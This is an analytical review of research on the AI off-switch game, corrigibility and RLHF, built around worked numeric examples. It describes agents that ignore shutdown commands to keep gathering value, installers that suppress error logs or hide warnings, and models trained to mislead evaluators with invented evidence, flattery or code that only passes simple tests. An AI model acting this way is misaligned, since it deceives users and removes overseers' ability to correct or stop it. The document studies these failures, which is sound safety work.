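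This works only if her decision depends on U. If the robot thinks she presses the switch at random, it learns nothing about U from a press, and waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. A robot that is already certain of U has nothing to learn from her, so it bypasses her if it thinks she might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing the human is sometimes right. They write that it would be irresponsible for a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch.

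### When to ask

The numbers in the next two examples are not from the paper. Suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. Waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 4 − 0.3 × e × 6 = 2.8 − 4.6e

Waiting is worth more than 1 only if the human's error rate e is below about 0.39. An agent that assumes e = 0 values waiting at 2.8 and always waits, however often the human really errs. An agent that correctly assumes e = 0.45 values waiting at 0.73, so it acts without asking.

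The same threshold determines whether the agent would take her advice. At e = 0.3, a "stop" lowers the probability that the action is good from 70% to 50%, which makes acting worth −1, so the agent stops. At e = 0.45, a "stop" lowers it only to 66%, and acting is still worth 0.56, so the agent would act whatever she said and doesn't ask.

### A veto that makes bad proposals look safe

Now suppose the action is probably bad: +4 with probability 0.2 and −6 with probability 0.8. Acting immediately is worth −4, so the agent would not do this on its own. But proposing the action to the human is worth 0.8 − 5.6e, where e is the probability that she misjudges it. If the agent assumes e = 0, it expects her to block the action whenever it is bad, so it values the proposal at 0.8 and makes it. The proposal's true value is negative once e exceeds about 0.14.

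| True error rate e | First proposal (acting alone is worth 1) | Second proposal (doing nothing is worth 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 1.88 | −0.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.42 | −0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | −1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −2.00 |

An agent that knew the human's error rate e was 0.2 wouldn't make the second proposal, and wouldn't carry it out even if she approved it. An agent that assumes she is infallible will propose anything with some chance of being good. If a proposal has only a 1% chance of being worth +4, the agent still values it at 0.04, even though it does harm on average if she errs more than about once in 150 decisions.

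Assuming that the human never errs also affects which plan the agent proposes. Suppose a modest plan is worth +2 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, while a reckless one is worth +10 with probability 0.2 and −50 otherwise. If she never errs, she vetoes either plan whenever it would do harm, so proposing the modest plan is worth 1.8 and proposing the reckless one is worth 2. The agent therefore proposes the reckless one. If she errs 5% of the time, proposing the modest plan is worth about 1.7 and proposing the reckless one about −0.1.

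*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a "natural" rule for choosing proposals, which scores each one as if the human always picks the better of the proposal and the status quo. Its "collaborative" rule allows for the chance that the human picks the worse one. With the figures above, the natural rule selects the reckless plan and the collaborative rule selects the modest one.

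### False alarms and missed vetoes

A single error rate combines two kinds of mistake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the human's reliability depend on whether the action is good or bad. If she stops a good action with probability f and approves a bad one with probability m, the first proposal is worth 2.8 − 2.8f − 1.8m and the second 0.8 − 0.8f − 4.8m.

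The agent's reason to obey a "stop" depends on f. If the human never stops a good action, a "stop" can only mean that the action is bad, and the agent should obey it even if she lets many bad actions through. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an assistance-game agent is guaranteed to shut down properly, and one is that the human doesn't request shutdown unnecessarily.

But whether a proposal is safe to make depends mostly on m. Someone who approves everything never raises a false alarm, yet with her the second proposal is worth −4, the same as acting without asking. The person who couldn't see the hidden flaws in her house was in this position. An agent that treats the human as perfectly reliable assumes that f is 0, which makes it obedient, and that m is 0, which makes it careless about what it proposes.

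### Obedience or better results

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculate when a robot should wait for a human who follows the Boltzmann formula, and so errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, and its slope π′(U) measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's worth. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is unsure what she wants and when her decisions track U closely.

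Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. But in a version of the game with simulated customers, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian amount. Past a certain point, extra uncertainty made it more deferential but less useful, and it lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues show that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her orders literally and so repeats all her mistakes. In the first example above, at e = 0.5, waiting for her gives up half the value of acting.

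A robot's obedience depends on how it infers what a person wants. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a robot that acts on the single reward function that best explains a person's orders so far is at least as obedient to her first order as any other robot. After one order, the best explanation is usually that she wanted exactly what she asked for. The paper also reports that this robot takes the same actions even if its estimate of her rationality is wrong, while a robot following the optimal policy may act differently. In the Boltzmann formula, the rationality parameter β multiplies the reward, so a wrong β rescales the best-fitting reward function but doesn't change how it ranks the options.

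Leaving out a feature the human cares about is more dangerous than including an irrelevant one. Suppose she orders a robot to take a slower road because it is prettier. If the robot's candidate reward functions cover only time and fuel, the order looks like a mistake, and the robot has a reason to ignore it. Milli and colleagues found that missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra ones make it more obedient. The robot with extra features still outperformed a blindly obedient one, so they recommend erring towards a more complex model.

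*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is good that such agents sometimes ignore shutdown commands. The answer depends on whether the agent's beliefs about the action are better than the human's decisions. If she decides at random and the agent knows this, then in the first example it acts without asking, which is worth 1 instead of 0.5. But if the agent is wrong about the odds and the action has only a 20% chance of being good, acting is worth −4, while asking would have been worth −2 because she would have stopped half the attempts. An agent that falsely believed her infallible would have asked, which would have halved the harm.

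### When the agent has ruled out the truth

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that designers can't rely on the agent to have sound beliefs about rewards. He constructs scenarios in which errors in the agent's set of possible reward functions remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, says that four of these scenarios violate standard conditions for corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an agent or shut it down.

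Suppose a programming error removes the −6 case from the first example, leaving the agent certain that the action is worth +4. If the agent knows that the human errs 10% of the time, it values asking her at 3.6 and acting at 4, so it acts. If it believes she never errs, asking and acting are both worth 4, and it has no reason to prefer either. If it does ask and she says "stop", it has observed something it considered impossible, and Bayes' rule doesn't define what it should believe next.

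Carey wants researchers to consider systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For instance, obedience might depend on one small, verified module working correctly rather than on the whole prior being right. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of guaranteeing such obedience in a value-learning agent.

An agent can be impossible to correct even if it has considered the right reward function and assumes the human is perfectly rational. In a block-building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person wants one of two shapes. The first shape requires placing the next block to the side, while the second allows placing it to the side or on top, with both moves equally good. The person wants the first shape, so she places the block to the side. A robot that assumes she picks at random among equally good moves raises its probability for the first shape from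 b to 2b/(1 + b). If b was 20%, it rises only to 33%, so the robot completes the second shape. She has no move on that turn that would prevent this if b starts below one third.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat the person's move as a signal. Someone who wanted the second shape would have placed the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block placed to the side must mean the person wants the first shape. The proof that this works in one step covers only games in which sending the signal leaves the person no worse off.

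### More than one round

In the original game, a robot that switches itself off gives up only the action it proposed. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, extends the game to many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. Even if the robot believes she never errs, it learns only that the first action is bad. The second might be good, and there are 99 rounds left to find out, so instead of shutting down, the robot skips a turn and then proposes the second action.

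They fix this by giving her a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without asking for shutdown. A human who never errs would say "wait" if the robot had anything useful left to do, so if she orders a shutdown, the robot gains nothing by staying on.

This repair fails if the robot knows that she makes mistakes. Take the first example's figures, with one possible action, an error rate e of 10% and independent errors in each round. After a shutdown command, the probability that the action is good is 21%. In a one-round game, acting would be worth −3.9, so the robot would obey. With 99 rounds left, it can ask again and, if she approves, act in every remaining round. The robot calculates that this option is worth about 26, so it ignores the command. If e were 0, the option would be worth nothing and the robot would shut down.

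Freedman and Gleave don't recommend misleading the robot into thinking that the human is rational, because it would then draw false conclusions from the human's mistaken approvals. In the second example, one wrong approval makes such a robot certain that the action is worth +4. If asking again carries even a tiny penalty, the robot never does, and a mistake worth −6 per round adds up to −600 over 100 rounds.

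One option is for the robot to ask the human only about small, simple steps, which she could judge more accurately. But then it has to ask constantly, and a household robot that needs permission to pick up each mug is of little use. A commenter also doubted that small steps are safe, because someone approving individual bits before an AI sends them over the internet would have no idea what they will do.

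The same commenter thought the post overemphasized irrationality. In the commenter's view, things are still "mostly fine" if the robot knows exactly how a person errs and its prior includes her real values, and serious trouble starts when the human model or the prior is wrong. The off-switch examples support this as far as results are concerned, since an agent with the correct odds and the correct e always picks the option worth most to her. But it won't always obey her, since it bypasses her in the first example at e = 0.45.

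One co-author of the post agreed that misspecification is a severe problem and thought it impossible to eliminate. She preferred systems that can tolerate a wrong model of the human, perhaps by staying uncertain among several models. The post is less pessimistic than its title. Its disobedient robots typically stay on and look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

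### Bounded rationality and options that don't compare

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the robot learns from the person's choices before deciding whether to defer to her. Her choices are noisy, especially between options she values about equally. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 such choices and estimated her preferences in one of four ways. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots using the other three methods, which represented uncertainty, sometimes did.

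A robot that believes the human never errs might still not defer to her. If it had no uncertainty about her preferences, it would be indifferent between asking and acting, and any penalty for communicating would lead it to act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages. They count any failure to defer as disabling the switch, which makes simply acting without asking sound more sinister than it is.

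Benavoli and colleagues later examined whether some of the apparent errors are really errors. Suppose someone cares about both price and comfort but has no settled way of trading one against the other. If a survey forces her to choose between a cheap hotel and a more comfortable one, she might pick the cheap one on Monday and the comfortable one on Friday. They show that a fully rational person who resolves such conflicts with varying weights looks error-prone to the robot. A robot that is certain of its estimate then has a reason to bypass her, even though the survey created the inconsistency.

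One proposal is to let the human answer that she can't compare the options. The robot can then represent her preferences as incomplete, and if she is otherwise rational, no alternative is clearly better than deferring to her. The preference data used to align language models usually leaves this answer out. Even when she can give it, she can misjudge two options she is able to compare, and whether the robot should defer then depends on the case.

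For shutdown, they suggest making obedience independent of the robot's estimate of the person's reliability. The robot would rank every outcome in which it obeys a shutdown instruction above every outcome in which it doesn't, however valuable the unfinished task. A large fixed bonus for obeying would have the same effect only if it exceeded the largest possible gain from the task, and a robot that learned the bonus from examples might set it too low. If obedience had absolute priority, the robot in the 100-round game would shut down even though it expected to gain 26 by staying on. This wouldn't protect the person from a bad plan she approved by mistake, because she wouldn't have told the robot to shut down.

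## Training on human feedback

If a person approves a bad plan by mistake, an agent that asks before acting carries out one bad plan. RLHF trains a model to produce more of whatever human evaluators approve, including what they approve by mistake. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems tuned with RLHF or its variants. The way these systems are trained has something in common with the two-model agent, though nobody built them to be the agents that Armstrong and Christiano argued about.

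### What the training maximises

In RLHF, evaluators compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score and uses the scores to predict the evaluators' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

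E[r(x, y)] − k × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this training. The constant k sets the penalty for moving away from π₀.

RLHF usually models evaluators' choices with the Boltzmann formula for two options, which allows for some mistakes but assumes that whatever evaluators tend to prefer is better. If 80% of evaluators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. It would learn the same gap if the confident answer were better and 20% of evaluators had chosen wrongly.

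Optimisation magnifies the error. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/k), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives the confident wrong answer 10% of the time and the hesitant correct one 90% of the time. Training raises the share of wrong answers to 31% at k = 1, 64% at k = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at k = 0.1.

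The reward model plays the role of the interpretive model, Q, in Taylor's formula. RLHF needs no equivalent of P, because training doesn't require predicting what people will say. It generates responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RLHF can therefore reward a forced "yes" without a coherent belief about the human. It falls under Christiano's first exception, for systems whose designers write the learning rule directly.

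The trained model might still form beliefs about its evaluators. Wang and colleagues define "reward hacking" as behaviour that raises the score while making the real result worse. They cite recent evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can learn to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. A model that did this and planned accordingly would be much closer to Armstrong's agent.

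### Fixed reward models and live ratings

Changing people's answers can increase a system's reward only if the reward depends on the changed answers. Suppose developers ask evaluators about the drug before anyone has taken it, and 40% approve of giving it. A reward model trained on their answers scores giving the drug below withholding it. Training against that fixed reward model teaches the system to withhold the drug, even if everyone who took it would ask for more. The system can exploit the evaluators' existing mistakes and the reward model's errors in imitating the evaluators, but it can't cause new ones.

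Now suppose the system learns from live ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, and it can offer them the drug during that conversation. Everyone who takes it says "yes". If the system ever tries giving the drug, training will reinforce this, and the system will learn to do so without any theory of why people approve. The same applies to flattery or pressure earlier in the conversation.

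Developers can also train in rounds, each time collecting ratings of the newly trained model, refitting the reward model and training again. The model's earlier behaviour then influences the later reward model. Wang and colleagues call this evaluator–policy co-adaptation and argue that it often stabilises the blind spots that the evaluator and the model share. New ratings help only if the evaluators notice what they missed before.

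### An installer that hides its errors

Evaluators can reward the wrong behaviour without being careless or dishonest. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. Their ratings correctly reflected what they wanted and what they believed had happened.

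Lang and colleagues study this problem, called partial observability, using the example of an AI that installs software. The AI must install a graphics driver and can then choose to install a package called CUDA. The driver is worth 1 to the user, CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5. The AI can also add a command that suppresses error messages. Hiding a failure carries a further penalty, set to 1 in the figures below.

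The evaluator sees only a log. If CUDA installs successfully, the installation appears in the log whether or not the AI used the error-suppressing command. If the AI tries to install CUDA, fails and suppresses the error, only the driver appears in the log, just as it would if the AI had installed the driver and never tried to install CUDA. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees only the driver in the log.

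Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it credits what she believes happened to what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, it selects the plan π that maximises

J_obs(π) = Σ P(s | π) × G_obs(s)

The sum runs over every possible sequence of events, s. P(s | π) is the probability that the plan π leads to s, and G_obs(s) is what the evaluator thinks s is worth after seeing its log. The user would want the AI to maximise J(π), the same sum with the true worth, G(s), in place of G_obs(s).

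| Chance that CUDA installs | Evaluator's suspicion | Plan | True worth, J | Worth as it looks, J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | 50% | Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Install CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Install CUDA and suppress errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

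When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the user is best off if the AI installs CUDA without suppressing errors, but RLHF selects the plan that suppresses them. The evaluator would have to be more than 83% suspicious to prevent this. A larger penalty for hidden failures lowers that threshold, to 50% if the penalty is 5 instead of 1.

More suspicion doesn't always help. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the AI should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious evaluator mistakes the short log for a cover-up, so RLHF selects an open attempt to install CUDA, which will probably fail. No level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right plan when the chance of success is above zero and below one third.

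The evaluator is equally suspicious whichever plan the AI follows. If she knew the AI's exact plan and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. For example, if she knew that it always suppressed errors, she could infer from a log that mentioned only the driver that CUDA had failed. At an even chance of success, she would then value the plan at 3, its true worth. By conservation of expected evidence, she would not be wrong on average, just as the single-model agent is not.

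### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways RLHF can go wrong here. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates a plan's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates them. A plan shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference plan, if it raises both E⁺ and J_obs. It shows overjustification if it lowers both E⁻ and J, so that the AI corrects the evaluator's low opinion but gets worse results. Their example is a student who spends a whole meeting with an advisor going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

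Their Theorem 4.5 applies when the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If RLHF's plan isn't truly the best, and the best plan isn't one that RLHF would select, then RLHF's plan must show at least one of these faults relative to the best plan. The reason is that

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

RLHF's plan looks better to the human evaluator than the best plan (it has a higher J_obs), but its true value, J, is lower. The difference between J_obs and J is E⁺ − E⁻, where E⁺ is the evaluator's average overestimation and E⁻ the average underestimation. This difference must be larger for RLHF's plan, so its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation. Overjustification is a lower E⁻ together with a lower J.

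Neither definition requires the AI to know that it is misleading anyone, so the theorem shows what training selects for without establishing what the trained AI believes. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains on the evaluators' comparisons without a separate reward model.

In a second task, the AI installs Python and can then install another package, NumPy. A successful NumPy installation doesn't appear in the log unless the AI turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the user doesn't want to read. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the AI may have installed it successfully or never tried. If the evaluator assumes NumPy was installed, the AI can skip the installation and still get credit for it. If she doesn't, the AI has an incentive to produce the long log.

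Lang and colleagues tested both tasks with a simulated evaluator. They fitted a reward model to the evaluator's choices and then calculated the best plan under that model. They also tried a version of RLHF that accounted for the evaluator's exact beliefs about each log.

| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator believes | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models her beliefs | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
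| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Install openly |
| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Install openly | Stop after the driver | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% | Silent log means success, 90% | Skip NumPy | Install with normal logging | Install with normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | Silent log means success, 10% | Install with detailed logging | Install with normal logging | Install with normal logging |

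Ordinary RLHF failed every time, and modelling the evaluator's beliefs fixed three of the four cases. The experiments confirm the calculations in a world with a few states, but the evaluator was as simple as the theory assumes, always forming a probability for each possible history and averaging over them. The theory also assumes that what she sees depends only on the state of the world. It doesn't cover an AI that tells her how well it has done, such as an asset manager that claims her savings are growing when they aren't.

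### What modelling the evaluator can recover

In the case that remained wrong, the system had a perfect model of the evaluator but still learned to suppress errors because it lacked information. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the suppressing command, so her choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. Suppose she considers them equally likely, and CUDA is actually worth 10 either way. She would make exactly the same choices if it were worth −90 when installed without the command and +110 when installed with it. An AI that adopted this second reward function would always use the command.

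Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the evaluator's choices can't determine. Their Theorem 5.2 defines it as the set of all changes to the values of histories that meet two conditions: some reward function could produce the change, and the change averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs about each log. More ratings of the same kind can't reduce the ambiguity. In some of their examples, an AI that acts on a reward function consistent with all the feedback does even worse than one trained by ordinary RLHF.

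Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred worth of each history. But they doubt that people form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and suggest instead modelling what people expect about the features they care about.

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. In their model, the worth of a history is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the human values it. Her feedback is the same sum, computed from the features she believes are present. Given her beliefs, a system can attribute her approval to the behaviour she thought she saw. If she praises the robot hand because she thinks it has grasped the ball, the system learns that grasping the ball is good.

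They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the observations can be combined, by adding, subtracting and scaling, to give the features of every possible history. The installer example illustrates this, though they don't apply the result to it themselves. Suppose the evaluator cares about four features: an installed driver, installed CUDA, a visible failure and a hidden failure. She is 50% suspicious and scores each log directly, as in their theory.

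- She scores an empty log at −3. She thinks it conceals a failure half the time, so a hidden failure is worth −6.
- She scores a log that mentions only the driver at −2, which is 1 more than the empty log, so the driver is worth 1.
- She scores a log that reports the driver and CUDA at 11, so CUDA is worth 10.
- She scores a log that reports the driver and an error at −4, so a visible failure is worth −5.

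The system now has all four values and correctly calculates that installing CUDA openly is worth 3.5 and suppressing errors is worth 3. It no longer needs her value for the suppressing command when the installation succeeds, because that command isn't one of the features she cares about. But her feedback can't show that the list of features is complete, so the designers have to assume it is.

They also have to know how suspicious she is. Suppose she thinks an empty log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure, but the system assumes she puts it at 90%. The system then treats her −3 for an empty log as mild annoyance at a failure she was almost sure had happened, and infers that a hidden failure is worth only −3.33. Suppressing errors now scores 4.33, so the AI suppresses them. In this example, any assumed figure above 60% has the same result.

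Lang and Forré don't expect designers to write down an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and if its own ambiguity vanishes. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the concepts people use. The proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical, so it is not evidence that the method works on real evaluators.

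### Hiding information with a correct model

An AI can have a reason to interfere with what a person sees even if it knows exactly what she wants and how she makes decisions. In an example with invented numbers, CUDA has installed successfully, but the log contains a warning that the AI knows is harmless. The user can keep the installation, which is worth 10, or undo it, which is worth 0. If she sees the warning, she undoes the installation 30% of the time. Otherwise she always keeps it. Showing her the warning is therefore worth 7 on average and hiding it is worth 10, so the AI hides it.

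An AI that serves the user's real interests gains from the result she gets, whereas the installer trained with RLHF gains from how the result looks. If CUDA failed to install and the user could fix it, the first AI would show her the error, while the installer might hide it. But a user who knew only that a message was missing from the log couldn't tell which AI she had.

An AI that wrongly believed the human never misread a warning would expect her to keep the installation whether or not she saw it, so it would have no incentive to hide the warning. An AI may interfere with what people see because it knows they make mistakes, so interference is not a sign that it overestimates them.

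### Evaluators misled by trained models

The theory predicts that models will learn to look better than they are, but it can't show how often this happens with real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks with about 150 hours of human evaluation. They compared how often each model's answers were correct, and how often people thought they were, before and after RLHF.

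In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which answers came from the model after RLHF.

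Each reading model was trained with one of two reward models. One was fitted to the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit, and the other to the judgments of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human ratings to fit a reward model for programming, so a program received the full reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

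| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

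Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column is the strongest evidence that the models' answers had become more misleading, because it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The questions were equally hard in both conditions, but the evaluators accepted far more of the wrong answers given after RLHF.

The reading models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and consistent arguments. The programming models wrote code that passed the evaluators' tests without being fully correct. Their code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

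In all three cases the reward was fixed and the models never interacted with these evaluators during training, so they can't have learned to change the evaluators' answers by trial and error. Instead, the reward shared the evaluators' weaknesses. In the programming task, the evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the two simple tests but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct, so a model that learned to pass the tests would also satisfy many evaluators.

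Training seems to have selected for some of the changes, while others look accidental. A program that passes two simple tests and fails the rest gets the same reward as a perfect one, so training did not reinforce the perfect one more. But a program gets no extra reward for being hard to read, because the tests run the code without measuring its style. The loss of readability was probably a side effect, though it also made the evaluators' job harder.

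The results also don't show that the models intended to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues used a probe designed to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on the models in this study. These models may have had no internal signs of deception, or may have had signs that the probe couldn't detect.

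The models had only seven billion parameters each and the time limits were tight, so the percentages don't transfer to current systems. But the results do establish that ordinary RLHF can make people worse at judging a model even when no one designs it to. OpenAI's report on its later o1 model, which Lang and colleagues cite, provides some evidence that the model sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important. But a model can know that an answer is false without planning to change what an evaluator wants or says.

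### What is misspecified in "Epistemic Traps"

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) claims that sycophancy, hallucination and strategic deception are rational behaviour for an agent with a false model of the world. If a false model alone could produce sycophancy, that would seem to contradict Christiano directly and prove Armstrong right, but the false model in the paper isn't a model of how people's words reflect their wants.

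In one account of sycophancy, an agent can either flatter a user or answer honestly. Its utility is 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise, so approval is the agent's goal, not evidence about a hidden reward function. The agent wrongly assumes that if flattery wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. The two rates, p_S for flattery and p_H for honesty, are actually independent.

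The agent fits θ to its experience. If it flatters a fraction f of the time, it settles on

θ = f × p_S + (1 − f) × (1 − p_H)

and it prefers flattery whenever θ is above one half. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 90% of honest ones. An agent that always flatters sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would earn only 40%, and keeps flattering. An agent that is always honest sees 90% approval, concludes that flattery would earn 10%, and stays honest. With these rates, an agent has to flatter more than 80% of the time for its experience to justify flattery.

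| Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty | Agent with a correct model | Agent with the false model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | Honest | Keeps doing whichever it started with |
| 90% | 60% | Flatters | Keeps doing whichever it started with |
| 60% | 40% | Flatters | Flatters |
| 40% | 60% | Honest | Honest |
| 20% | 40% | Honest | Alternates between the two |

An agent that wrongly assumes users are perfectly reliable can get stuck flattering them when honesty would earn more approval, but the same assumption can also keep it honest when flattery would earn more. Xu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.5 that an agent with a correct model always flatters users who prefer flattery. The usual worry about RLHF is that evaluators do reward flattery, and in that case sycophancy arises because the agent values approval for its own sake. Christiano's claim was about agents that treat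 approval as evidence, so this result does not refute it.

In their account of strategic deception, the agent's false belief is instead about the chance of being caught. The agent can be honest, which is worth 10, or attempt a deception, which is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Deception has the higher expected value if the chance of being caught is below 45%, but the agent can only estimate that chance within a fixed range. If the whole range lies below 45%, the agent deceives no matter how often it is caught, and if the whole range lies above 45%, it is always honest.

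Xu and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the true risk of being caught falls inside its range. They assume that honesty is actually the better choice, so the true risk is above 45%. If an agent can't believe in any risk that high, the truth lies outside its range, and its deception does depend on a false model. But this false belief is the opposite of the one in dispute. The agent deceives because it underestimates how reliably people will catch it, and it would be honest if it thought people always caught deception.

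Xu and colleagues also tested six families of language models in more than 30,000 trials, without retraining the models. In the sycophancy experiment, each model chose between flattery and honesty 50 times in a row and could see the results of its last ten choices. The models behaved much as the theory predicts across different combinations of approval rates for flattery and honesty. They were reliably honest only when honesty won approval more than half the time and flattery less than half, and they switched between the two most often when both rates were low.

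A simpler rule would produce the same pattern without the belief that the two approval rates add up to one. An agent that repeats a choice after approval and switches otherwise will tend to stay with any choice that is approved more than half the time and abandon any that is approved less often. The experiment therefore can't show that the models hold the false belief described in the theory.

In the deception experiment, prompts made a model overconfident, pessimistic or conflicted about the risk of being caught. The overconfident model attempted deception almost every time, even when it was nearly certain to be caught, and the pessimistic one hardly ever did, even when there was no risk. This shows that an instruction can outweigh the evidence a model is given. The experiments didn't involve any training, so they don't show whether training on human feedback would give a model such a fixed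 belief.
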